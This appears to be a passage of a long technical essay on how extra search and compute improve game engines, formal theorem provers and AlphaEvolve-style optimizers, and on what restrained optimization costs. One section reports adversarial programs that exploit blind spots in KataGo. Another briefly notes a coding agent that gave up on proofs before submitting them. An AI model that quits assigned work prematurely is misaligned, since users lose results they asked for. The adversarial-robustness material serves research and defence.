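Chess engines get stronger with more thinking time, but the gain per doubling has shrunk. *Useful data* includes an older test in which Stockfish, with eight minutes per game plus a few seconds per move, played a copy with an eighth of that time. The slower player led by 218 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. *time odds matches*, an undated set of self-play tests, shows smaller gains. Four successive doublings, from one second to 16, added 37, 35, 15 and 27 Elo for Stockfish 14 and 55, 47, 44 and 34 for Komodo Dragon 2.5. In a forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a user reports that an older Komodo gained 81 Elo going from two seconds to four, compared with 47 for Dragon 2.5.

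Draws account for part of this decline. Two engines that rarely make a losing mistake will mostly draw from a balanced opening, even if one is clearly stronger. In a more recent test in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while Stockfish 14 had the same time, four times as much, or eight times as much. The testers used one set of fairly balanced openings and one set that gives one side an early advantage. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

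With balanced openings, 62% of these pairs ended level when both engines had the same time, and 92% did when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much. With unbalanced openings, only 49% ended level with that same eightfold time. The testers also calculated a measure based on the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, which ignores level pairs. Its scale differs from ordinary Elo, so only changes along a row of the following table are comparable.

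| Average gain per doubling of Stockfish 14's time | From equal time to 4× | From 4× to 8× |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 26 | 12 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 38 | 42 |
| Pair measure, balanced openings | 52 | 53 |
| Pair measure, unbalanced openings | 61 | 48 |

In balanced openings, the Elo gain falls by half, but the pair measure hardly changes. The extra time still made Stockfish 14 better at winning the pairs that had a winner, but fewer pairs had one. Draws probably don't explain the whole drop, because in another test with unbalanced openings, a 20% time advantage was worth 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 and only about 25 to Stockfish 15.

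Gains are larger in Go, which usually has no draws because the scoring includes half a point. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the Elo of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of visits per move. Their estimates imply a gain of about 240 Elo per doubling between 8 and 512 visits. For an older KataGo network, they extrapolated a gain of 834 Elo from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or about 148 per doubling. Both figures come from games between versions of the same program, which may not predict results against a very different opponent.

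### Trees in which deeper search plays worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some artificial game trees, a program chooses worse moves when it looks further ahead. This effect became known as search pathology.

Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. Let w be the probability that a position is won, independently of its neighbours. A position is lost exactly when both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. This has probability w², so w = 1 − w², which gives w ≈ 0.618.

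Now suppose the program's estimate is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position and at every depth. When the program looks one move ahead, it counts a position as won if it estimates that either of the next two is lost for the opponent. For a position that is really lost, both of these estimates have to be right, so the error rate is

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

For a position that is really won, the error rate falls to about 7%. The average over all positions is about 12%, worse than the 10% without search. Repeating the calculation gives 14% for searching two moves ahead, 19% for four and 25% for six.

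The program goes wrong because it takes the better of two estimates, so one error in its favour is enough to make a lost position look won. A larger tree contains more chances for such errors. In this model, small error rates grow by about 24% on average with each extra move of depth, so looking one move further improves the program's choices only if the estimates there are wrong at least about a fifth less often.

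Real games usually avoid this problem for two reasons. Neighbouring positions are similar, so a player who is a queen ahead will still be winning after many different moves. Estimates also tend to improve towards the end of the game, and they are no longer needed once the search reaches a finished position. The gains in Hex, chess and Go suggest that these effects usually outweigh the accumulated errors, at least against ordinary opponents.

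### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. Its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple restriction on passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the restricted program. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

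Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by reaching positions it misjudges, and a Go expert on the team learned to do the same without a computer's help. The expert won even when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

KataGo lost less often as it searched more, but the improvement was gradual. The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97% is clear. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

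The adversary's lead over KataGo shrank from about 620 Elo points to about 160 as KataGo's search doubled 11 times. KataGo gained roughly 40 Elo per doubling, compared with an estimated 148 in ordinary games between KataGo versions. The comparison is rough because it involves different networks and an extrapolation, but it suggests that search helped much less against this adversary.

Retraining had a similarly limited effect. From December 2022, the program's developer set a small share of KataGo's training games to begin from positions like those the adversary had exploited. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again.

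Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot. New adversaries beat all of them in a substantial share of games:

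| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

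The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they involve different adversaries with different amounts of training. More search helped much more against some attacks than others. One new adversary's win rate against the program from the nine-round defence fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

Defending against a known adversary took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and the defended program usually beat all earlier adversaries. But the final adversary needed only 26% of the compute used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues think that training against more attacks, or replacing self-play with a method that produces more varied opponents, might work better. None of their three defences kept the search close to human play, although people easily avoid these mistakes.

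The adversaries' wins were valid under the rules of Go, and the scoring did not need to change. The error was in KataGo's learned guide, which rated losing positions as almost certainly won and sent the search towards them. Training can correct such an estimate only in positions that come up during training, or in similar ones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its opponent made the same errors and nothing steered the games towards positions that would expose them.

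An exact final result therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions along the way, especially when an opponent is looking for errors in the guide. But the blind spot is little reason to make a program pursue wins less hard, since more search reduced the losses even here. A program searching for a proof faces no such opponent, so a blind spot would mainly make it miss proofs.

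## Experiments that give provers and program optimizers more search

Barring bugs in Lean, extra search can't make an invalid proof pass, so experiments need only measure how often it finds a proof where less search failed and how much compute each additional proof takes. Recent experiments have used between two minutes on one processor and 500 processor-days per problem.

### How AlphaProof spends a larger budget

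AlphaProof's three-billion-parameter neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each round of the search, called a simulation, uses the same three steps as in AlphaZero, with some changes.

First, the search chooses a path down the tree by a rule like AlphaZero's, which needs a value that is higher for better positions. Hubert and colleagues therefore convert the estimated number of remaining tactics, T, into

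Q = γ^(T − 1),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a branch that is one tactic from the end has Q = 1, and a branch that needs eleven more has Q = 0.35.

Second, the search samples several tactics from the network at the new position and runs them in Lean. It discards any that cause an error and merges those that lead to the same position. Lean therefore prunes the tree throughout the search as well as checking the result.

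Third, the search passes the network's estimate for the new position back up the path. If a tactic has split a goal into two parts that need two and seven more tactics, the search passes up the estimate of seven, because it counts the longest branch rather than the total.

AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies, but AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position. A bad estimate can delay a proof, perhaps beyond the budget, but it doesn't rule the proof out as long as the network sometimes proposes the right tactics.

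### Training on variants of a single problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can also learn at test time from variants of the problem. Google's language model Gemini writes some of them, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Another program makes others by systematically changing the hypotheses and goals. Promising variants, such as those that closely resemble the original, are used to generate more for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each problem.

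A copy of AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove these variants along with the original problem, and trains on the proofs it finds. It stops working on the variants once it has proved the original. Some variants are false or pointless, but Lean checks every proof, so the network can't learn an invalid step from them.

AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These problems also asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, which had to be found before it could be proved. Gemini proposed 500 answers per problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers on two of the problems, but only 7% on the third. Gemini could safely propose many answers because a wrong one would not lead to an accepted proof.

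### What the extra compute achieved

Hubert and colleagues measured solve rates on two difficult sets of problems that AlphaProof had not trained on: 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The budgets are averages per problem on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

| Method | Compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
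|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the search time 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, raised the solve rates by 10.5 and 11.5 percentage points, or a little over four points for each tenfold increase. Test-time learning with 500 TPU-days used a thousand times as much compute as the 12-hour search and added about another 15 and 17 points, or roughly five for each tenfold increase. Hubert and colleagues compared it only with the 12-hour search, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much a far longer search would have achieved without it.

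The solve rate was still rising at the largest budget, but the compute needed for each additional solution had risen much faster. On the Olympiad set, the 12-hour search solved about 27 more problems than the two-minute search, using about five TPU-days for each additional problem. Test-time learning solved about 38 more than the 12-hour search, using about 3,400 TPU-days for each. In total, it used 129,000 TPU-days on the set's 258 problems, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

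The benefits were also uneven. After test-time learning, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems in the Olympiad set, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

More search could not always make up for less training either. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and networks from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search. In Hex, Jones had found that training and search could replace each other at a steady rate, but a Hex program can list every legal move, while AlphaProof can only search tactics that its network generates.

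### A later test on research mathematics

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. Its test set of non-open problems contains 100 chosen at random. Half are solved research problems, and most of the others are simpler statements used to check whether the definitions work. A slightly updated AlphaProof, without test-time learning, solved 43.1% of the 100 problems with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000.

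Both the gain and the increase in compute were much smaller than on the Olympiad problems. The 5.6-point gain came from 16 times as much search, up from about 0.05 to 0.8 TPU-hours per attempt. That is about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase, close to the earlier rate.

The same data allow a rough comparison between a longer search and a second attempt. Suppose AlphaProof solves a certain problem with probability p in each run. A second run helps if it succeeds where the first one failed, so it adds

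p · (1 − p)

to the chance of a proof. This is also the variance of the result of a single run. Added up over all 100 problems, the number of extra proofs to expect from a second run therefore equals the variance of the total score between runs.

The scores at 1,000 simulations came from ten independent runs and had a standard deviation of 1.2, so a second run should add about 1.2², or 1.4, problems. Each of the four doublings from 1,000 to 16,000 simulations also added 1.4 problems on average. At the smaller budget, repeating the search was therefore about as good as doubling its length, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of the variance. At 16,000 simulations the standard deviation was 0.9, so a second run would add only about 0.8 problems.

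General language models gained far more when they could run Lean. Claude Opus 5 solved 38.6% of the test set when it had to write each proof in one attempt without tools, and 68% when it had access to Lean. By the same calculation, a second independent attempt without tools would add about four problems. The two settings did not have equal budgets, but Lean's error messages evidently helped much more than another attempt would.

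But neither AlphaProof nor Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of 100 open conjectures from the same collection in the first runs, which had modest budgets. Other systems and mathematicians have since settled several of them.

### A simple loop around a general language model

AlphaProof needed its own network and long specialized training. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far a general language model could get with access to Lean and a large budget. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, built a simple loop.

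The prover edits a Lean file. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and remaining goals. The prover can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, or test part of a proof. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, a language model reads the whole transcript and summarizes the verified progress, the failed approaches and the useful lemmas. The prover then continues from the same file with this summary. This repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out.

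With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the full set of Putnam problems, in a single run each. Further attempts solved the last two and brought the average cost to about $18 per problem, including failures. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, had also solved all 672, at about $74 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems from FATE-X. The model predates that Olympiad, so it can't have memorized the solutions, but Moalla and colleagues can't rule out memorization for some of the older problems. Some successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of summarizing or 95 hours of activity.

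They also ran h1 on the 100-problem test set from *Formal Conjectures*, which makes it possible to compare budgets:

| System | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 1,000 simulations | 0.05 TPU-hours | 43.1 (average) |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | 0.8 TPU-hours | 48.7 (average) |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | under $0.30 | 50 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
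| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | under $9 | 66 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | up to $100 | 66 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

AlphaProof Nexus is a more elaborate Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple loop matched it with the same model at a quarter of the maximum cost.

The two Gemini results show that a search can still be improving without being worth the extra money. With a cap of $25 per problem, the whole run costs at most $2,500, or about $38 for each of the 66 proofs. Raising the cap to $150 adds seven proofs, but h1 also spends another $125 on each of the 27 problems it still can't solve. That adds $3,375, plus up to another $125 for each of the seven new proofs, so each additional proof costs between about $480 and $610.

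Whether that is too much depends on what a proof is worth. A company competing for first place on a benchmark might pay $500 for one more solution, while a mathematician who needs a routine lemma might rather spend an hour proving it by hand. Waiting for a better model can also be cheaper than extending the search. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 66 solutions for under $9 per problem, compared with $25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

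### One long attempt or several shorter ones

A prover with money left can continue its current attempt or start again. If a $50 attempt succeeds 30% of the time, three independent attempts cost up to $150 and succeed 66% of the time. Spending $150 on a single attempt is justified only if it succeeds more often than that. It might, because the prover has already found useful lemmas and ruled out some approaches, but it might do worse if the prover keeps pursuing a bad idea.

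Moalla and colleagues tested this on five problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching or exceeding that rate with three shorter attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts succeeded more often than a single attempt.

The success rate is weak evidence about open problems in general, because AlphaProof Nexus had already solved all five. The researchers chose six problems it had solved and excluded one from the comparison because h1 failed on it in all 16 attempts. Each of these attempts ended when Lean timed out, so a larger budget for the language model might not have helped.

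How a prover uses its budget can matter more than the budget's size. Another simple loop, AxProverBase, makes one round of tool calls and then rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 cap, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, compared with 69 for h1. Over 40% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, an error that h1's setup rules out.

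The best interval between summaries was also a moderate one. With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 50 of the Putnam problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every ten turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200. Frequent summaries force the model to start over too often, while a very long transcript seems to make it less effective.

Longer reasoning before each step also increased the number of problems solved and lowered the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the Putnam problems on a low reasoning setting, at $20.63 each, and 99 on a high setting, at $5.34 each. The high setting used more computation per step but needed far fewer attempts at compiling a proof.

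### Open problems and the cost of failures

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus keeps a population of partial proofs, which language models extend and revise. It can also call AlphaProof to prove individual steps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the full system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempted problem, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

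h1 attempted 236 open problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and settled eight. One result concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest n for which any colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. h1 proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k. It also disproved several statements that turned out to be faulty versions of the intended conjectures.

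A larger experiment suggests that many obscure open problems are much easier. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) asked language models to prove or disprove 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of whole-number sequences. With a cap of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, with a cap of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44.

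AlphaProof Nexus had settled 44 of the same 492 conjectures, fewer than a third as many as Opus 4.8. Its language model was a few months older, which may explain part of the difference. Adding a library of 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve Adamczewski's results, and neither did using a more complex agent that had memory and could delegate tasks.

One possible reason elaborate search brought so little benefit is that partial proofs have no exact score. In AlphaProof Nexus, language models rank them by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search favours the higher-ranked ones. As in KataGo, an approximate guide can misdirect a search even when its final result can be scored exactly. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

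Adamczewski found that the solve rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200. Steady progress at this rate requires exponentially growing budgets. One would expect this pattern if the cost of solving a problem varies enormously and each tenfold increase makes a similar number of additional problems solvable. If the trend continued, raising the cap from $200 to $2,000 would settle about ten more conjectures in the 100-problem subset, at $8,000 to $10,000 each.

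Reported averages can make such searches look cheaper than they are. Adamczewski gives an average cost of $10 per conjecture for Opus 4.8, but this covers only the conjectures it settled, and it failed on 345 others. If all the failed attempts ran to the $50 cap, they cost $17,250, which raises the cost per settled conjecture to about $127. A mathematician who has a list of minor conjectures and would be happy with any result should use this larger figure, because they can't know beforehand which attempts will succeed.

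The conjectures are also less important than the word "open" suggests. A language model selected them partly because they were not famous, and nearly half have no links or references in the database entry for their sequence. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

### What these comparisons leave out

None of these budget comparisons included a version that optimized less hard as a precaution. Understandably, nobody tested a quantilizer, which would sometimes return a proof that Lean had rejected. The experiments therefore measure the value of more search, but don't directly measure how much performance is lost through restraint.

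The closest comparison is between two systems that differ in when they give up. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the model decide when to stop, and it sometimes stopped without submitting its proof or gave up after a rejection. With Opus 4.8 and the same prompt and Lean tools as h1, it solved 73 of the 100 FATE-X problems. h1, which starts another round after every rejection, solved 83. Some of the difference may be due to h1's summaries, so stopping early probably accounts for fewer than ten problems.

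A similar test used six open Erdős problems and a cap of $150 per attempt. A single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts told the model not to give up merely because a problem was open, but they also explained the tools and the rules, so persistence may not account for the whole effect. Both results are still consistent with the theory that, when the checker is reliable, stopping early mainly loses solutions.

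### AlphaEvolve and graded scores

A Lean proof either passes or fails, but in many problems the goal is to find the object with the best score. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 problems, mostly of this second kind.

One example is to find a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles and no loops of length four. A conventional search would start with a random network and add or remove one connection at a time. AlphaEvolve instead searches among programs that produce networks:

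1. It starts with a few simple programs.
2. A scoring program runs each one, counts the connections in the resulting network and subtracts a penalty for any forbidden loops.
3. AlphaEvolve selects some of the higher-scoring programs and asks a language model to write modified versions.
4. It scores the new programs, keeps the better ones and repeats the process.

Searching among programs helps because many good mathematical objects have a short description in code, while most mediocre ones don't. But asking a language model for a new program is far slower than changing one connection, so for most of the problems AlphaEvolve evolved programs that carry out a search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single request to the language model can then lead to millions of quick trials.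 Early in a run, programs that search broadly tend to do well, and later ones often specialize in small refinements.

AlphaEvolve softens its maximization only to explore. It sometimes builds on programs other than the best one, but it does so to find a better object, and it keeps the best object it has found.

### Does it do better than resampling?

Independent sampling is a useful baseline for these systems. Jones compared the Hex results to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest draw wins. A player with ten times as many draws as the opponent wins ten games out of eleven, which is a lead of 400 Elo. An agent that learns from its earlier candidates should gain more than 400 Elo from ten times as much compute, while an agent that keeps reworking a poor first idea may gain less.

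Georgiev and colleagues did not report Elo when they tested AlphaEvolve's computing budget, but one of their tests allows a rougher comparison with resampling. They ran AlphaEvolve with between two and 20 parallel threads on a problem about a mathematical inequality. If AlphaEvolve were only resampling, more threads would reach a given result sooner, but with about the same total number of requests to the language model. With 20 threads, it beat the best published result much sooner but needed more requests in total. This is probably because later proposals benefit from earlier results, and threads that run at the same time have fewer results to build on. The measurements were noisy, so this is only modest evidence that AlphaEvolve does better than resampling.

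The same problem shows that the strongest model is not always the best value. A cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one, but cost about 15 times less per unit of text read and 30 times less per unit written. If the requests were similar in length, it was about 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. Beating the published result with it cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so repeated attempts did not make up for using a weaker model.

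Runs that occasionally used cheaper models sometimes did better than runs that used only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average. The bad ideas do little harm because the scoring program filters them out.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. It worked best when small changes to a program changed the score gradually, which let the search improve programs step by step. Georgiev and colleagues add that experts could probably have achieved some of the improvements with conventional methods. The main advantage was speed, because preparing a new problem took at most a few hours on average.

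A high score also doesn't prove that a program works in cases that weren't tested. In a more ambitious mode, AlphaEvolve looked for one program that solves a problem for every size n, but the scoring program could test only a limited range of sizes. For one problem, in which a set has to contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction that scored well in these tests. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

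## Experiments that soften the search itself

An experiment can directly measure how much restraint hurts performance only if it keeps the objective fixed and changes how hard the program maximizes it. The closest examples come from games, where researchers restrained a search to make it play more like a person.

### A penalty for unusual moves in chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started from networks that imitate people. For chess they used the Maia networks, which predict the moves of Lichess players at a given rating. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They then added an AlphaZero-style search with 50 visits per move.

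The search's bonus for plausible moves is proportional to c · P, and here P is the probability that a person would play the move. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the resulting visit counts approximately maximize

expected value − λ · KL(human policy ‖ search policy),

where λ is roughly c divided by the square root of the number of visits. A large c therefore keeps the program close to human play, and a small c lets it follow its own value estimates.

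Jacob and colleagues measured how often the program's top move matched the one a person had played, and how often the program beat the same network without search. The chess figures are for the Maia network that imitates players rated about 1900.

| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves predicted | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
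| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

A moderate penalty gave the best predictions of human moves, probably because strong players also look ahead, but the program always played better when the penalty was weaker. In chess, the most human-like setting had an 88.0% win rate against a common opponent, which is a lead of about 346 Elo points. The weakest penalty had a 94.4% win rate, a lead of about 491. The most human-like setting was therefore about 145 Elo points behind the weakest penalty in chess, and about 230 behind in Go by the same calculation. These gaps are estimates because the settings did not play each other.

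The programs chose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, and a larger c spreads the visits more widely, so some of the loss could come from more random play. However, when both sides played much less randomly, the gap grew to about 180 Elo in chess and 300 in Go, which means randomness alone doesn't explain the loss.

The results also don't show that c = 0 would be best. The same bonus makes the search try moves it has rarely tried, and without it the search could stop exploring a good move after one bad estimate. In this formula, c controls both the penalty and the exploration.

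### Why a penalty can help in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, and an attack often needs another player's cooperation. Jacob and colleagues used a version without messages between players, so each had to guess what the others would do.

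piKL-Hedge considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and looks one turn ahead. It repeatedly adjusts every player's strategy towards orders that would have done better, with a penalty of λ times the strategy's divergence from human play. A network trained on human games estimates the value of the resulting positions.

They tested one copy of the program against six copies of the imitation network, and also in a mixed pool of eight programs that included a similar search without a penalty. An average player scores 14.3% in both settings.

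| λ | Score against six imitation players | Score in the mixed pool | Score of the search without a penalty in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

Against imitation players, a light penalty raised the score by about six points, more than chance would easily explain. In the mixed pool, only one of the five penalties put the program ahead, by 1.6 points, which is not much larger than the uncertainty. Heavy penalties did badly in both settings.

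Chess and Go have two players with opposite interests, so a perfect strategy guarantees its result whatever the opponent does. Diplomacy has no such guarantee, and the best order depends on what the other six players do. Suppose an attack gains 1 point if a neighbour moves away and loses 1 if the neighbour stays, while defending gains nothing. If people in that position move away 80% of the time, attacking gains 0.6 points on average. A search that uses a figure of 30% will estimate a loss of 0.4 and defend instead.

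piKL-Hedge applies the penalty to its model of the other players as well as to its own orders. Better predictions may therefore explain the whole gain, and the experiment doesn't separate them from the effect of playing more conventionally. The search without a penalty was also restrained to some extent, because it took its candidate orders from the imitation network.

Jacob and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost of the penalty in two-player games with opposite interests. When both players use the method, neither can gain more than

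λ · ln(1/m)

by switching to another strategy, where m is the smallest probability that the human policy gives to any action. If m is 0.0001 and payoffs range from 0 to 1, this is 0.009 for λ = 0.001, but 0.92 for λ = 0.1, which is almost no guarantee. In Colonel Blotto, a small two-player game about dividing coins among fields, they found that a perfect opponent could gain more as λ grew. The two-player results agree with the theory that restraint costs performance when the objective is exact and the opponent's likely behaviour doesn't matter.

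### Hanabi and the cost of random moves

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints and try to play cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. After three mistakes the game ends and the team scores zero. For each possible move, the search in these experiments imagines many possible hands and finishes the game with the imitation network playing both sides. It then picks a move with probability proportional to

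human probability · e^(estimated score / λ).

At λ = 0 it simply takes the move with the highest estimate.

| λ | Score if one player searches | Score if both search | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 25.3% |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 56.0% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 60.2% |
| 2 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 62.4% |
| Imitation without search | 8.8 | 8.8 | 63.6% |

The search assumes that the partner plays like the imitation network. A light penalty adds just 0.6 points when only one player searches and this assumption is true, but 2.9 points when both search and it is false, because the penalty keeps each player closer to the play that the other's search assumes. This supports the explanation that, in games with several players, the penalty mainly corrects a wrong model of the other players.

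Correcting the search's estimates also helped more than softening the search in a variant where every player always takes its most probable move. With one searching player, which used a learned model to guess its own cards, a light penalty raised the score from 22.8 to 23.1. Replacing the learned model with an exact calculation, without any penalty, gave 23.5.

The Hanabi results also show how much random choice lowers the score. The imitation network scored 8.8 when it picked moves at random according to its probabilities, and 19.7 when it always took its most probable move. The gap is so large partly because a few bad moves can reduce the whole game's score to zero. Similarly, a chess program with a 1% chance of a losing mistake on each of 40 moves makes at least one such mistake in 33% of games.

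Still, none of these experiments measures how much rating a strong engine would lose by choosing at random among its best few moves, or by deliberately playing at a limited strength. A random choice between two moves might do no harm if both win with perfect play, but it could lose the game if one wins and the other only looks equally good.

### Training towards the best result

A search for a single mathematical construction or a fast program needs only one good candidate. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method designed around this fact. Unlike AlphaEvolve, which keeps its language model fixed, TTT-Discover trains the model on its own attempts at the problem during the search. It then returns the best solution it has found.

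Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward R. TTT-Discover instead uses an entropic objective,

ln(average of e^(βR)),

where β controls how much the best attempts count. Dividing by β makes different settings comparable without changing which policy is best. As β approaches 0 the result approaches the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum.

Suppose a cautious policy always earns 0.6, while a risky one earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. The risky policy's average is 0.55, so ordinary training favors the cautious one. At β = 10, the risky policy scores 0.78 and the cautious one still scores 0.6. The risky policy scores higher once β exceeds about 3.

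Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a fixed β is hard to choose, because a large value can make early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. They therefore recalculate β for each group of 64 attempts that start from the same earlier solution. They weight each attempt in proportion to e^(βR) and raise β until the weights' divergence from equal weights reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Splitting all the weight equally among the better half of the attempts would produce the same divergence.

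For example, if 63 attempts earn 0 and one earns 1, β is about 3.4 and the successful attempt gets 31% of the weight. If the successful attempt earns 0.1 instead, β rises to about 34 and the attempt still gets 31%. A small improvement late in training therefore has as much influence as a large one early on. A single attempt never gets all the weight, because that would require a divergence of ln 64, or about 4.2.

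The method can also build on any earlier solution. It chooses one using a version of AlphaZero's rule, with solutions in place of moves. P is larger for higher-ranked solutions, so promising ones are chosen more often, but neglected ones can still be chosen. Q is the best reward reached directly from the solution rather than the average, because one excellent descendant is enough.

### Results on mathematics and GPU kernels

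With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each run made 25,600 attempts over 50 training steps and cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared these runs with best-of-25,600 sampling from the same model.

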